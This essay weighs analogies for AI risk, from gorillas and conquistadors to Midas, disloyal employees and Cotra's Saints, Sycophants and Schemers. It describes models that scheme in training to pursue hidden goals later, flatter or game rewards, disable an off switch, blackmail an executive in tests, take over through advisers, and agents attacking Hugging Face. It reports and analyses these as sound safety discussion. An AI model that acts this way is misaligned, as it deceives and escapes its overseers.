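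The clearest failure of the gorilla analogy is that gorillas did not make humans. No gorilla chose what humans would want, tested an early version of them or had a way to switch them off. People have all these opportunities with AI, and Bostrom himself called getting to make the first move an advantage.

Carlsmith notes that people also often compare AI systems to aliens, which can help listeners imagine a mind with unfamiliar aims. But nobody on Earth would have shaped the aliens' aims, whereas developers train AI systems, largely on human writing.

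### Invasive species

Some people compare AI to an invasive species, which is also a rival but usually not a clever one. In 1859 a settler in the Australian colony of Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. Their descendants spread across much of the continent, ate crops and pasture, and proved impossible to remove.

This is another case of indifference, but unlike in the gorilla analogy, somebody introduced the rabbits on purpose, for an ordinary reason, and could not reverse the decision. A developer might likewise release an AI system because it is useful and then be unable to recall it if it could copy itself.

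Rabbits, however, adapt without planning. When the Australian government used a virus against them, the survivors passed on their resistance, much as a pathogen becomes resistant to a drug. The rabbit analogy is therefore close to the hazard analogies, and someone who takes it seriously will expect an AI system to spread and adapt but perhaps not to deceive anyone. AI Impacts instead uses the same rabbits to argue that competition can leave all the competitors worse off.

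### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

People are far more intelligent than gorillas, and a listener might conclude that AI is safe until it is similarly far ahead of people. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small lead can be enough for a takeover.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited its survivors. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised that he came in peace, and then seized the emperor at their meeting.

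Steel, horses and guns helped Cortés conquer Mexico, but Kokotajlo doubts they were the whole explanation. He asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. The warriors would have known the country much better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered it. He concludes that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. They were good at finding out who resented whom, even in places they knew little about.

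In the AI version, Kokotajlo suggests that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, so an army of robots need not fight an army of people. The advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who didn't. People often ask how software could take over anything without a body, and this is one answer.

Disease is the obvious alternative explanation, because smallpox killed many Aztecs during the war and a plague had struck the Incas before Pizarro arrived. After Matthew Barnett and other readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

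His third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, is his best evidence. Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso wanted only ports, so his success doesn't show that a small force can conquer a whole empire without an epidemic.

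Kokotajlo predicted that a third case would exist before he found Afonso, which gives some protection against choosing only convenient examples. A better test would also count failed expeditions, such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés. He marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived.

The analogy with the conquistadors illustrates hidden motives, since Pizarro lied about his intentions and the Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies. The analogy doesn't explain how such motives could arise in something people built to help them, because the Incas had not trained Pizarro and his ambitions were already fixed when they met him.

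### Literal-minded servants

In stories about magic servants, the trouble starts with a request. Wiener's 1960 article uses "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell to stop it. It also retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200. A visitor then tells him that machinery has killed his son at work and that the company is paying the family £200.

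The broom comes from a poem by Goethe and the paw from a story by W. W. Jacobs (The Atlantic, 2014). Wiener used them because he had watched machines learn. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, a checkers program could beat the person who wrote it. He worried that such machines would act faster than people could understand what they were doing, so people would know to intervene only when it was too late. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that nobody is buying the bottles.

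Wiener concluded that people using a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He thought a machine trained on war games might win on points while letting its own country be destroyed. According to Arbesman, Wiener returned to the monkey's paw in his 1964 book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, and warned that such a machine would sacrifice its own side unless its definition of victory required survival.

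Wiener grouped these tales as stories about literal-minded magic, but they differ. The broom has a reasonable task but no instruction to stop. The paw's maker, as Arbesman recounts, meant it to teach people that interfering with fate brings sorrow, so it is more like a trap than a clumsy servant. In a third story that Wiener mentions, a fisherman frees a hostile genie who has vowed to kill him. Wiener had already used a hostile genie in 1949, warning in a passage reprinted by Vice that it would not willingly return to the bottle and that people had no reason to expect it to be well disposed to them.

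### King Midas and the missing variable

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, added King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In the 2017 talk he called the mistake the "King Midas problem". The wish came true exactly, but the objective was wrong, so a more skilful servant would only have ruined Midas sooner. This is why Russell told the Future of Life Institute about a robot that pursues the wrong objective "brilliantly".

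Russell also stated the problem mathematically. If an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, even if people care about them.

A bottle factory, for example, might have 100 hours of labour a week to divide between production and maintenance, with each hour of production making 50 bottles. Here *n* is 2, but if the objective counts only bottles, *k* is 1. The owner might have wanted ten hours of maintenance, which would leave 90 hours of production and 4,500 bottles. The system sets maintenance to zero and makes 5,000, because each hour moved to production adds 50 bottles and the objective doesn't include maintenance. The program has no bugs, but the owner mistakenly left maintenance out of its objective.

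In the Midas story and most of the other old stories, nothing resists human control, so Russell adds an example in which a machine would. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is more like a spreadsheet with a wrong formula than like an agent, because it goes on carrying water when the house is already full but never tries to stop the boy from finding the spell.

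As a remedy, he proposes a machine that aims to give people what they want but is uncertain what that is. Suppose a household robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan will gain its owner 10 points and a 40% chance that it will lose her 10. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected gain is 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it leaves the switch alone and she stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected gain is 6 points (0.6 × 10). A robot that was certain the plan was good would expect 10 points either way, so it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

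Russell expects this kind of uncertainty to make machines more controllable and deferential. The calculation assumes that the owner can recognise a bad plan and that the robot already cares about her interests. It doesn't address the case of a servant that knows exactly what she wants but has other aims.

### Do genies resemble the models of 2026?

The analogy with a literal-minded genie fits systems that understand instructions poorly, such as a program that maximises bottle production without any concept of a warehouse. A language model of 2026 usually understands what a warehouse is, and if someone asked it to run a bottle factory for maximum production, it would probably ask how many bottles the owner could sell.

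The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not misunderstand their instructions either, since they often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. A literal-minded servant would have kept trying to exploit the one flaw it was allowed to use until it ran out of time.

Literalness still matters in training, because a score can fail to reflect what people intended, much as a genie can grant the wording of a wish but not its intent. When OpenAI's training rewarded a model for copying software that it should have recreated, the developers, like Midas, got what they asked for, which was high scores. The resulting model may understand what people meant and still have learned to do something else.

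The genie story is dangerous in practice because listeners may think that people can avoid the problem by wording their requests carefully. Careful wording helps when an instruction would otherwise be ambiguous, as many are in long tasks, but not when a model understands the rule and breaks it.

### Slaves and employees

Wiener also used the comparison of an intelligent slave, which fits a capable model better than the broom does. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, and he thought these wishes contradicted each other. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that the slave must often have controlled his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

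The slave understands his orders and has his own reasons for following or evading them. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) uses an employee for the same purpose. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, adjusts a large network of simulated neurons until it performs a task well. Cotra compares this to hiring and training a worker, because the developer sees good performance but not what produces it. An employee who believes in the company, one who enjoys the work and one who wants the money may all do the job equally well. A model's motives could be stranger than any of these, so she also speaks of "alien employees".

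Security specialists call an employee who abuses legitimate access an *insider threat*. Anthropic's researchers applied the term to models that blackmailed an executive in their tests. The comparison is useful for designing safeguards. Locks do not stop someone who has a key, so companies also limit what each employee can reach, keep records and require two signatures for large payments.

Requiring two signatures protects a company less when both employees are copies of one model. If one employee in 100 is dishonest and the company picks two at random to approve each payment, both will be dishonest in about one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If there is a 1% chance that a model is dishonest and the company uses two copies of it, the chance that both are dishonest is close to one in 100, because if one copy is dishonest, the other probably is too. A second model from another developer might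 be a better check, though similar training could give both models the same fault.

Developers also have some advantages over employers. They can run a copy of the model through the same situation a thousand times, or go back to an earlier version. But an employee who steals risks prison, and nobody knows of a punishment that would reliably deter a model.

### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

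Cotra's main analogy puts people in the position of an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to advise her. She must hire someone to run the company, invest her wealth and make the decisions a parent would, such as where she goes to school and when she visits the dentist. She cannot see CVs or check references, so she has to rely on interviews and work trials that she designs herself.

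The job attracts many applicants, of three kinds:

- *Saints* want to look after her long-term interests.
- *Sycophants* want to please her now, or to satisfy the letter of her instructions, whatever happens later.
- *Schemers* want control of her company for purposes of their own, and will behave well until they have it.

She might ask each applicant to explain their plans. But she can't tell a good investment strategy from a bad one that sounds good, so a Sycophant may get the job with a bad strategy, and a Schemer will describe whatever plan will get them hired.

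The eight-year-old could also show the applicants how she would make decisions and hire whoever copies her most closely. But if an adult really ran the company the way an eight-year-old would, it could go bankrupt. A Schemer could also imitate her until she signed the contract, and then stop.

Or she might let several applicants run things for a while, under conditions where none of them can take over, and hire the one who makes her happiest or puts the most money in her account. This is the most realistic test, but Sycophants and Schemers have as much reason as Saints to do well in it, so she might hire one of them and may have lost her money and power by the time she is old enough to see her mistake.

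More tests of this sort don't help. Suppose 100 adults apply, of whom 20 are Saints, 40 Sycophants and 40 Schemers. If 90% of each kind pass the work trial, the successful applicants are 18 Saints, 36 Sycophants and 36 Schemers. Saints are still 20% of the group, so the child has learned nothing about motives.

The trial could even make things worse, because a Saint will insist that the child go to the dentist, and she may mark him down for it. If only 60% of Saints pass, they will make up 12 of the 84 successful applicants, or about 14%. A test helps only if dishonest applicants behave differently from honest ones while the child is watching, and she can recognise the difference.

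### What corresponds to training

In Cotra's comparison, the child stands for a person training a powerful model, the hiring process for training, and the applicants for the many possible models that would score well. Training finds one of these models using *stochastic gradient descent*. The model attempts an example and receives a score, and the method slightly strengthens some connections in the network and weakens others so that the score would have been higher. This happens millions or billions of times. The score depends on the model's outward behaviour, which is also what the child judges applicants by.

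Several different models can therefore do equally well in training. Cotra imagines teaching a network to recognise "thneebs" from pictures in which every thneeb has the same shape and is red. Most people would call an object of that shape but another colour a thneeb, but researchers have found that networks usually go by colour. Both rules classify every training picture correctly, so we can only tell which one the network learned by testing it on a new picture in which shape and colour don't match.

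Her Sycophants are models that pursue human approval. If a model acting as a financial adviser earns approval when clients make money, it might put their money into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay very well until they collapse. If people notice and disapprove, the model may learn to serve its clients properly or to hide the losses better. People looking only at its results might not be able to tell which it had learned.

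A Schemer behaves the same as a Saint in training, but does so in order to pursue its own goals later. Suppose developers train a model to design drugs. Early on, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, and the model comes to value that knowledge for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is in training and that its developers want drugs. If it openly pursued physics, they would notice and train the interest away. It therefore designs drugs as well as it can until it is free of their control, and then turns to physics.

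The analogy covers both the wrong goal and hidden motives. The Sycophant resembles the literal-minded genie but is subtler. The analogy also explains why intelligence makes the problem harder, since the adults understand the tests better than the child who designed them.

The hiring analogy is imperfect because applicants are already adults, whereas training forms a model gradually, which is partly like raising the people one will later hire. Developers can examine early versions that are too simple to deceive them, and change the training if they find a bad tendency. They can also read a model's written reasoning, which is a little like a child reading the applicants' diaries, though a clever applicant might write a misleading diary.

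There may also be a dangerous fourth kind of applicant. An adult could pass any test of honesty because he sincerely wants to help the child, and still be wrong about what is good for her, especially if he came from a very different culture.

Cotra reports disagreement about almost every part of the story. Optimists doubt that models will have long-term goals, and some find her three characters too human. They think Saints may be the easiest kind of model for training to find, and that developers could reward Sycophants for reporting one another's misconduct. Pessimists expect Schemers to cooperate with one another instead. The Hugging Face case gives the pessimists a little support, because METR found no transcript in which an agent alerted a human to what the others were doing. But nobody had offered those agents a reward for reporting, so the case does little to test the optimists' proposal.

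She also says that optimists expect developers to solve these problems in weaker systems and carry the solutions over, while pessimists think there may be only a couple of years between the first true Schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is positive about how well aligned current models are, but gives one reason why this doesn't settle the dispute. The post says that alignment would be comparatively easy if developers only had to train away faults they could readily detect. The child can likewise dismiss any adult she catches stealing, but that doesn't protect her from those she doesn't catch.

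### Child kings, tiger cubs and mothers

AI Impacts compares people surrounded by advanced AI to a child monarch such as Henry VI, who became king of England as a baby. The monarch has all the official power but cannot use it, because the advisers are so much more competent. The child can lose control even if every adviser is honest. Similarly, if AI systems make most decisions well, people may hand over more and more decisions until nobody is in a position to object.

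In this case people lose control without a Schemer, so honest advisers would not remove every danger. AI Impacts also gives two replies. The first is that people already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks without losing power to it. The second is that people already deal with companies more competent than any individual, partly by making them compete for customers, and could do the same with AI systems.

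In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton compared people developing AI to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. The owner has to decide what to do while the cub is still small, but its behaviour then can be a poor guide to how it will behave when it is stronger. Similarly, an AI system that is harmless because it is weak will not necessarily stay harmless as it becomes more powerful.

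The tiger cub analogy explains growth better than deception, because a playful cub isn't hiding a plan to attack later. It also makes the future look more certain than it is, since people know what a tiger cub grows into, but researchers disagree about what goals more capable AI systems will have. The analogy also makes containment look easier. A strong enough cage will hold a tiger for life because the tiger never understands locks better than its keeper does, but an AI system might come to understand its safeguards better than the people who run them.

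Later that year Hinton proposed a more hopeful analogy, that of a mother and her baby. The mother is far more capable, yet the baby largely controls what she does, because she cares about it and cannot easily ignore its crying. He suggested that developers try to give AI systems something like a maternal instinct, but acknowledged that he didn't know how to do this technically.

Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and people to her baby is the only one here that mainly depicts success. It counters the assumption that the more intelligent party must always dominate, and it shifts attention from restraining a system to shaping what it cares about. But evolution gave mothers their instincts over millions of years, and babies had no part in designing them. Care is also different from obedience. A loving mother takes scissors away even if the baby protests, and adults might not want an AI system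 to treat them like that. Babies also grow up and take over their own decisions, which people in Hinton's comparison might never do.

### The same five questions

The table compares the main analogies on the five questions asked earlier about bombs, pathogens, emissions and cigarettes. It leaves out the mother because her case involves no harm to explain.

| | What does the harm? | Who decides? | Does it react to safeguards? | Who is to blame? | What is the remedy? |
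|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and gorillas | Hunting and lost habitat | People, for reasons of their own | Yes, with far more foresight than gorillas have | People, though most meant no harm | Avoid creating a stronger species, or make it care |
| Cortés | Conquest with local allies | Cortés | Yes, by deceit and new alliances | Cortés | Unite against him |
| King Midas | The granted wish | Midas | No | Midas | Word the wish better, or be able to cancel it |
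| Disloyal employee | The employee's actions | The employee | Yes, by hiding them | The employee, perhaps also a careless employer | Limit access, check the work, dismiss the employee |
| The heir's Schemer | The adult's misuse of the company | The adult | Yes, starting with the interview | The adult, since the child could not have known | Find a test that reveals motives |
| Tiger cub | The grown tiger's attack | The tiger, by instinct | A little, by looking for a way out | The owner who kept it | Cage it or give it up while it is small |

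Of these analogies, the Midas story is the most like the bomb. A person makes the decision, the magic carries it out, and nothing resists a safeguard. Someone who hears only the Midas story may understand that a goal can be wrong but not expect a system to interfere with attempts to correct it.

The employee and the Schemer come closest to a misaligned AI system on the second and third questions, because they choose the harmful steps and plan around whoever is watching. They fit less well on blame. When an employee steals, people tend to see the company as a victim. But if a model breaks into another company's computers, its developer is more to blame than an employer who happened to hire a thief, because the developer trained the model.

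In most of these comparisons, there is also no way to change what the agent wants, whereas a developer can train the next model differently. The Aztecs could not change what Cortés wanted, and a company that catches an employee stealing will usually dismiss him instead of trying to make him honest.

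## How can analogies with agents mislead?

In a podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, asks why she didn't choose golden retrievers, which people also raise and which rarely attack anyone.

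### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows misalignment is possible, but he argues that it doesn't show misalignment is likely, and that audiences treat it as if it did.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* breaks an argument by analogy into three steps: one thing leads to some result, a second thing is similar enough in the relevant ways, and so the second thing leads to the same result. In this case, hand-raised chimpanzees sometimes attack their owners, AI systems are similar enough to chimpanzees, and so AI systems may attack theirs. The whole dispute is about whether AI systems are similar enough, and describing a chimpanzee attack vividly does nothing to show that they are.

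Barnett makes the same complaint about the analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Some researchers conclude from this that training could produce a system with goals its developers didn't want. Barnett asks why they don't compare training to what one person learns in a lifetime. He quotes Quintin Pope, who argues that modern people have each learned afresh from their own experience, so they are not ancient people moved to a new environment.

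The analogy with human lifetime learning may be no more reliable. If AI models learned as people do, giving them easy material before hard material should help a great deal, but according to *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), nobody had yet convincingly shown that it does.

Barnett also thinks comparisons with aliens and wild animals leave out where AI systems come from. Developers train them on human data, inspect them and select the ones they like. He expects AI systems to share people's concepts, speak their languages and enter society gradually, with more regulation as their effects grow.

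This is a good objection to the idea that an AI system would be incomprehensible, but it doesn't show that the system would be safe. A con artist knows what his victim will believe because he shares nearly all of her concepts. Being shaped by developers doesn't guarantee that a system will be safe either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Barnett would still use analogies to explain a new idea or create a mental picture. He would also accept them as evidence of how often something happens, but only if the speaker looked for every relevant case instead of picking one. Suppose someone lists 50 kinds of animal that people have raised by hand, and 20 of them (40%) became dangerous as adults. If ten of the 50 are domesticated and only one of those became dangerous, the rate is 10% for domesticated animals and 47.5% (19 of 40) for wild ones.

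Which rate applies to AI depends on whether training is more like breeding dogs or taming a chimpanzee. Developers select models for good behaviour, much as breeders select dogs. But people have domesticated very few species, and each took many generations. A complete list of animals can't settle which comparison is better, but it shows what the two sides disagree about.

### Replies to Barnett

Chris Leong, commenting on Barnett's post, wrote that few people are strong abstract thinkers and that "most people need something more concrete to latch onto". He considered giving up analogies a losing strategy. He also defended the chimpanzee analogy, arguing that many people assume an AI system will turn out well if its developers raise it well, like a child, and that the chimpanzee shows a good upbringing may not be enough. Barnett replied that appearances can deceive, but that he saw no strong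 reason to think they do with AI.

Another commenter, RobertM, valued analogies because they compress a whole view into a few words and so help people quickly find out where they disagree. For example, if one person compares AI to a chimpanzee and another compares it to a golden retriever, they will soon discover that they disagree about training.

David Manheim objected to comparing AI with pathogens, but he defended analogies here because nobody can examine AI systems that don't exist yet. Barnett had called his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", which Manheim thought was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Barnett did describe AI systems as "born directly into our society", which suggests children, but he had warned readers that the passage was a deliberately evocative picture and not an argument.

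These replies make a good case that people need analogies, especially in short public warnings. But Barnett never asked for a complete ban, and the replies don't solve the problem of which analogy to choose. A speaker who knows only that the audience needs something concrete could choose either animal.

### Resentment and ambition

Comparing an AI system to a person may lead listeners to assume it has human motives. An employee might steal because he resents his manager, and a conquistador might invade for glory. The argument for misalignment doesn't depend on either motive, as the example of the theorem-proving system shows.

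This mistake can make people too relaxed as well as too frightened. Someone who thinks the danger comes from resentment may conclude that a system without feelings is safe. Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents reasoned this way.

People readily attribute motives to things that aren't human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this tendency, including a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. A speaker who compares an AI system to an employee may mean only that it plans, but listeners will probably imagine human feelings and motives as well. Avoiding agent analogies wouldn't stop people from imagining motives, though, since people saw them in the shapes without any analogy.

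The best reply to this objection is that people can attribute goals to a system without attributing feelings to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program. The easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen, and this works whether or not the program wants anything in the way a person does. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*.

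Psychologists also distinguish between attributing *agency* to a mind, which includes planning and self-control, and attributing *experience*, which includes pain and pleasure. In a study that Freire and colleagues describe, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that ordinary users keep the two apart. A speaker could therefore compare an AI system's planning to a disloyal employee's without implying that the system has feelings like an employee's.

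### Plainer language

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell would go further and change the wording. Mitchell (2024), in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, opens with a neural network pioneer who compared the arrival of large language models to a space alien's. Freire and colleagues report that she thinks phrases such as "alien intelligence" and "AI thinks" can mislead scientists as well as the public. She cites an older warning that programmers who name some code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. One might write that an AI system's output contains the answer instead of writing that the system "knows the answer".

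Mitchell's advice works well for the company whose AI system holds back payments. "The system wants to hoard cash" makes the system sound greedy. A plainer version leaves out the greed but keeps everything that makes the system an agent: "The system chooses actions that raise the month-end balance, and when a clerk blocks one, it tries another."

Plain language can also leave out too much. "The software delayed some payments and drew on a credit line" is accurate, but a reader would take these for two separate faults. The connection between them is what matters for misalignment, and a writer has to mention a goal, or something like one, to explain it.

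Freire and colleagues suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives "remain grounded in human design and use". The term doesn't imply that the system feels resentment or ambition, but it may reassure people too much, because its definition mostly excludes misaligned systems.

No vocabulary is completely neutral, either. The National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language* points out that even the terms "machine learning" and "neural network" compare machines to minds. A writer who avoids "wants" and "thinks" will still need some such terms.

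### Science fiction

Talk of AI systems that act against people reminds many listeners of films, and Barnett's list of analogies includes an explicit comparison of AI risk to *Terminator*. Critics worry that this association will lead audiences to dismiss the danger, or to expect robots that hate people, as in films.

Some scholars reject describing AI as an agent at all. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that AI is an agent, not a tool, and could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this "erroneous" and associates it with transhumanism, a movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, and with "strong tech-sector backing". The objection relies on the stricter definition of an agent mentioned earlier and on who benefits from the claim, but who benefits has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

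There is little evidence that people dismiss the danger as science fiction. Few of Rethink Priorities' respondents did, and the statement they had read contained no agent analogy, so replacing agent analogies with hazard analogies would not have prevented that reaction.

Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments Freire and colleagues cite, found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about the harm AI does now. This counts against the idea that readers widely dismiss such warnings, though some may have dismissed them even as average concern rose. The experiments don't show whether an analogy with an agent would do better or worse than a plain description.

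Since July 2026, speakers have been able to correct the film version of AI by describing a real case, the attack on Hugging Face. This works better than arguing about films, because the attack involved no robots or hatred, and the agents were interested in something as mundane as an automated scorer.

### Blaming the machine

People who see an AI system as an agent may also blame it instead of the company that built it. Freire and colleagues write that if a self-driving car causes a crash, people might talk about the car's poor judgement when its developers or operators are responsible. They fear that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agents".

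*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) answers this objection by separating agency from responsibility. When an employee causes harm, a court may hold the employer liable for negligent hiring, even though the employee is an agent. Comparing an AI to an employee therefore gives people a familiar reason to hold the company responsible. Speakers who worry about blame have a good reason to prefer this comparison to ones with aliens or conquistadors, since nobody in those stories built or hired the invaders.

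How people assign blame also depends on what the system did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
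|---|---|---|
| The user told the system to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The system chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People blame a machine when it chooses the harmful step, which is partly reasonable, since the user in the second story had asked for nothing illegal. But they blamed the machine less than they blamed a person. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack, the human's average blame rating was 94.

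In another version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have predicted the AI system's hacking. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the loss as the system. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the system. Seeing the system as an agent did not stop people from holding its developer responsible.

That result is only a partial reply, because participants rated each party separately and could give everyone a high score, while a newspaper or a court may look for one culprit. They also knew from the story what the developer had done wrong, whereas a headline about a "rogue AI" may not mention a developer.

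Other research suggests that working with AI can increase the blame on people. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants, in which a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who was at fault. Participants held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI system than if it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human.

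These experiments changed who was involved or what they did, not how a writer described them. The evidence on the effect of description is mixed. Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor in which people divided responsibility between an AI system and its creators differently depending on whether the system was called an agent or an instrument. Hou and colleagues found no shift of blame towards AI when the wording made it the doer.

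Sometimes the technology itself makes it hard to assign responsibility, whatever we call it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says that an autonomous system may have no human operator, and that responsibility may become too diffuse to matter. One of its suggestions is to find ways to hold the AI itself accountable, or an associated party such as its owner. Calling such a system a tool would not give it an operator. But when the company is known, a writer can name it, as in "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face", which describes agents and still tells the reader whose they were.

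### Two kinds of mistake

Analogies with agents suggest that a dangerous AI must want something in the way people do. Listeners therefore look for hatred or ambition, and may relax if they find none. Analogies with hazards such as bombs instead suggest that someone must be using the AI to do harm, so listeners look for a terrorist or a hostile government.

Someone could make both mistakes at once and assume that all AI risk comes from either criminals who use chatbots or robots that resent people. The company's accounts system would fit neither category, because nobody had told it to borrow and it left suppliers unpaid without any hostility towards them.

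### Rewriting one sentence

Speakers can try to avoid these mistakes in at least three ways. Leong proposed pairing an analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining where AI lies between them. A speaker can also keep one analogy and state where it fails, or describe the danger directly, as Barnett prefers. The table applies each method to the sentence "AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons."

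| Method | Rewritten sentence | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Pair two analogies | AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but managing it could be like managing a disloyal employee. An AI system needs no feelings, any more than a bomb does, but like the employee it can plan and hide its plans. | 41 |
| State the difference | AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but no warhead has ever picked its own target, and AI agents already have. | 22 |
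| Describe the mechanism | A company can train an AI system to pursue a goal and find that it pursues something else. If the system is capable enough, it may hide this, get around attempts to stop it, and cause a great many deaths. | 40 |

In the paired version, each analogy corrects the other. The employee analogy shows that AI could cause harm without anyone using it as a weapon, and the bomb analogy shows that great harm doesn't require feelings. But describing AI as "between" a bomb and a person suggests that all three lie on a single scale. An AI system may be close to a bomb in what it feels and close to an employee in how it plans. In other ways it is like neither, since no bomb or employee can make a thousand copies of itself. The speaker therefore has to compare them one feature at a time, which makes this version the longest.

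The choice of pair matters too. A chimpanzee and a golden retriever would help an audience think about how likely misalignment is. But both have drives of their own, so the pair would not correct the idea that AI must have them too.

Stating the difference takes 22 words, as many as the 2023 statement. It keeps the sense of scale and corrects the idea that someone must aim the weapon. But it doesn't explain why an AI system would pick a target, or why nobody could switch it off. An editor could also cut everything after the first comma, leaving almost the original. Putting the difference first would reduce that risk: "AI agents have already picked their own targets, which no warhead has ever done."

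Geoffrey Hinton used a similar method in a remark that Barnett lists among his examples. He said that AI was like nuclear weapons because everyone would lose a nuclear war, and that the same was true of "these things taking over". He used the comparison to argue that countries share an interest in preventing a takeover, and he stated that danger explicitly instead of leaving listeners to infer it from the bomb.

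The direct description avoids both mistakes and is the only version that mentions a company. However, it doesn't convey scale as immediately. It also raises questions, such as why training would go wrong, which is useful in an article with room to answer them but not on a placard. Leong's objection that people need something concrete applies most strongly to this version.

The speaker could add a sentence about the attack on Hugging Face, a real case that is concrete without being an analogy. Barnett's warning about selection applies here too, because one striking incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen. An honest speaker would also mention that the attack took place during a security test.
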